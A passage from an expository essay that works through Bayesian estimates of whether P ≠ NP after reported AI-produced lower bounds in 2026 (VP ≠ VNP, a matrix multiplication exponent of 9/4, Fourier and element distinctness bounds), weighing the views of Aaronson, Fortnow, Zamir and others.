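Counting 1,000 equally likely scenarios shows why. In 950 of them, both P ≠ NP and VP ≠ VNP hold. In the other 50, P = NP. The proofs rule out every scenario in which VP = VNP. For the 950 to make up 96% of the scenarios that remain, about 990 must remain, so VP = VNP in only about 10 of the 50. Someone with Aaronson's figures would therefore have thought VP ≠ VNP about 80% likely even if P = NP. The table gives the result for other starting opinions about VP ≠ VNP, with the starting confidence in P ≠ NP fixed at 95%.

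| Old probability of VP ≠ VNP | Its probability if P = NP | New probability of P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 90% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 96.0% |
| 98% | 60% | 96.9% |
| 97% | 40% | 97.9% |
| 96% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% |

The proofs could therefore have been strong evidence that P ≠ NP only for someone who thought that if P = NP, then VP = VNP would probably hold too. There is no known theorem that supports this view. Aaronson gives his probabilities in whole percentages, so allowing for rounding, his figures are consistent with any earlier probability of about 98% or more.

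The same method works for the earlier drop, because P = NP would make ETH false. Of 1,000 scenarios, 30 have P = NP. For these to become 5% of the total, the refutation of ETH must have eliminated 400 scenarios, which implies a prior of only 40% for ETH. Someone who was equally sure of P ≠ NP but gave ETH 90% would have had to lower their confidence in P ≠ NP to 70%. That drop is much larger than any in the table, but Aaronson gave his numbers in passing, so nobody should read too much into them.

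The calculation for VP ≠ VNP also assumes that P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP. Bürgisser's theorem starts from the non-uniform form of P ≠ NP, so it does not rule out VP = VNP if P ≠ NP but SAT has small circuits. Suppose that 10 of the 950 scenarios with P ≠ NP have both small circuits for SAT and VP = VNP. The proofs eliminate these too, so reaching 96% confidence in P ≠ NP requires a prior of about 98% for VP ≠ VNP instead of 99%. The proofs could even lower confidence in P ≠ NP. If those 10 scenarios were the only ones with VP = VNP, P ≠ NP would hold in 940 of the remaining 990, which is just under the original 95%. But small circuits for SAT would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so most theorists would give such scenarios very little weight.

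Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and that programs can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. A 4% chance that P = NP is therefore also not the same as a 4% chance of useful programs for SAT.

### The other algebraic lower bounds of November

On 24 November Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP might come the next day or in a year, and that he had no idea which. OpenAI then published two more lower bounds. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off.

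The first concerns ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω additions and multiplications. The schoolbook method gives ω ≤ 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered this bound to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. According to Computational Complexity, the record was still about 2.371 in August 2026, before OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which would mean multiplying matrices almost as fast as one can write down their entries (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI's lower bound shows that ω is exactly 2.25.

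Aaronson had doubted that ω was 2, but he had never expected a proof of ω > 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. Gasarch had begun to suspect that 2.25 was optimal, but it had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compares this with trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long felt sure was impossible though they had no idea what a proof would look like.

OpenAI's other result is about the Fourier transform, which turns a list of N numbers into N weighted sums of them. For two numbers a and b, the sums are a + b and a − b. Since the 1960s the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about N log N operations. OpenAI proved that the right number is

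N · (log N)^(1/2 + o(1)),

counting gates that form a weighted sum of two earlier results. For N = 2^64, ignoring constants and the o(1), this is 8 gates per number instead of 64. Again the lower bound matches the upper bound.

These two theorems are small steps towards P ≠ NP. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a bound of order n^2.25 is only about the 1.125th power of the input size, and the Fourier bound is smaller still. A proof of P ≠ NP through circuits needs a bound that grows faster than every power of the input size. Among the three November results, only VP ≠ VNP has such a bound, and all three are about algebraic circuits rather than Boolean circuits.

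Aaronson is optimistic because OpenAI's model proved ω > 2, which he had thought was about as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. The models may be able to solve problems of that difficulty, or ω > 2 may have been much easier than he believed. In the second case, his sense of difficulty is unreliable, which is some reason to doubt that P ≠ NP is as hard as it looks but a poor basis for a forecast.

### Whether a proof is near

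Fortnow's view did not change. On 24 November he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that P versus NP was still far out of reach, because VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for dealing with general computation. On 3 December, after also seeing the 9/4 lower bound, he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon, because there is too much to do on the way.

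A commenter named Patrick objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or days, so being confident that AI will fail is like being confident that people would fail for centuries. His example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. It might once have seemed unprovable because a proof has to rule out every denser arrangement, much as a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast program. Mathematicians proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick is more willing to bet against the current models than against AI in general.

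This is a good objection to "in my lifetime", but it does not show that a proof is close. It also assumes that doing more research in parallel can speed up progress on P versus NP, while Fortnow envisions many steps that have to come one after another.

Fortnow acknowledges in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he has been wrong about the speed of AI before. In 2022 he described a system that could fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs as a distant dream. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. He has given up predicting what they will prove next, except that he still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

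Most of the disagreement is about that exception. Kanade, like Fortnow, thinks new methods are necessary. But in the New Scientist comments that 张 relays, Gur says the proofs of VP ≠ VNP went far beyond existing techniques. If the models can produce methods that experts did not have, the lack of a known method is less reason to doubt them than to doubt a human research group.

A list of solved problems also gives too favourable a picture, because failures are rarely reported. In October Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of its results brought P versus NP any closer to being settled. Quanta Magazine describes the AI companies as particularly keen to settle the question, and a commenter on Aaronson's blog linked to a site where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof. Nobody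 has published a proof so far, but this is only weak evidence because the models that proved the November theorems are so new.

### A Boolean lower bound in the matrix multiplication paper

In early December, it became less speculative to ask whether success with algebraic circuits predicts success with Boolean ones. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found a Boolean lower bound in the 9/4 paper, which OpenAI had not pointed out. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. For a list of n items, the bound is n times a power of log n.

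This is the first superlinear lower bound on general Boolean circuits for a natural problem in P or NP, which researchers had sought since the 1970s. Element distinctness is in P, and therefore also in NP. The best earlier lower bounds for explicit functions in these two classes, such as 4n − O(log n), were all linear. The refutation of ETH gave a superlinear bound, but for a much larger class, E^NP.

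The paper states the bound for tensor networks in which each table has three wires, and Boolean circuits translate easily into such networks. A gate with two inputs and one output becomes a table whose entry is 1 if the output bit is correct for the two input bits, and 0 otherwise. Extra tables copy any bit that several gates use. For each input, exactly one labelling of the wires is consistent with all the gates, so if we fix the output wire to 1, the network's sum equals the circuit's output. The number of tables is at most a constant times the number of gates, so a superlinear bound for networks gives one for circuits. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) contains a Lean proof of this translation and a successful rebuild of OpenAI's Lean code. The power of log n in the bound is positive, but nobody has worked out its value.

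The translation works because the bound applies to any network that gives the right values on every list. The argument from VP ≠ VNP to Boolean circuits lacks this kind of bound, called a functional lower bound. So an algebraic method has now produced a Boolean result, but it did so in the matrix multiplication paper. Neither proof of VP ≠ VNP has yet yielded anything similar.

A slightly superlinear bound is also far from a superpolynomial one. Circuits of nearly linear size can solve element distinctness by sorting the list, which puts equal items next to each other, so a much stronger bound needs a harder problem and perhaps a different method. Zamir calls the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and says researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound, so it is too early to say how far the idea extends. A Boolean version of the n^2.25 bound for matrix multiplication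 would be a better sign, since it would exceed the input size by a fixed power. The algebraic bounds for the permanent rose very quickly in the autumn, but those proofs could use structure that Boolean circuits do not have.

As an illustration of how his expectations changed, Zamir said he might have put the chance of settling P versus NP at 1% one day and 5% the next, though he stressed that a proof is still unlikely. That change multiplies the odds by about five. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP is true rose from 95% to 96%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. Zamir was estimating the chance of a proof and Aaronson the chance that the statement is true, and it is reasonable for the autumn's results to affect the first much more than the second.

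### Rumours of unpublished results

Some of the speculation concerns work that nobody outside the companies has seen. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain, from several sources, that AI labs were holding back at least one major result in cryptography, but much less sure what it was. Rumours then spread that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic announced an attack on an encryption method the following Monday, but the method is not in wide use and the attack would require a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* listed, under the label "Rumor", a Washington Post report of warnings from the US National Security Agency about another unpublished discovery.

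None of this is evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP exists. Finding a fast factoring program for ordinary computers would count slightly in favour of P = NP, because P = NP implies that such a program exists. Someone who had given P = NP a 4% chance and the existence of such a program a 40% chance would have to raise their estimate for P = NP to 10%. The discovery would not settle the question, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete.
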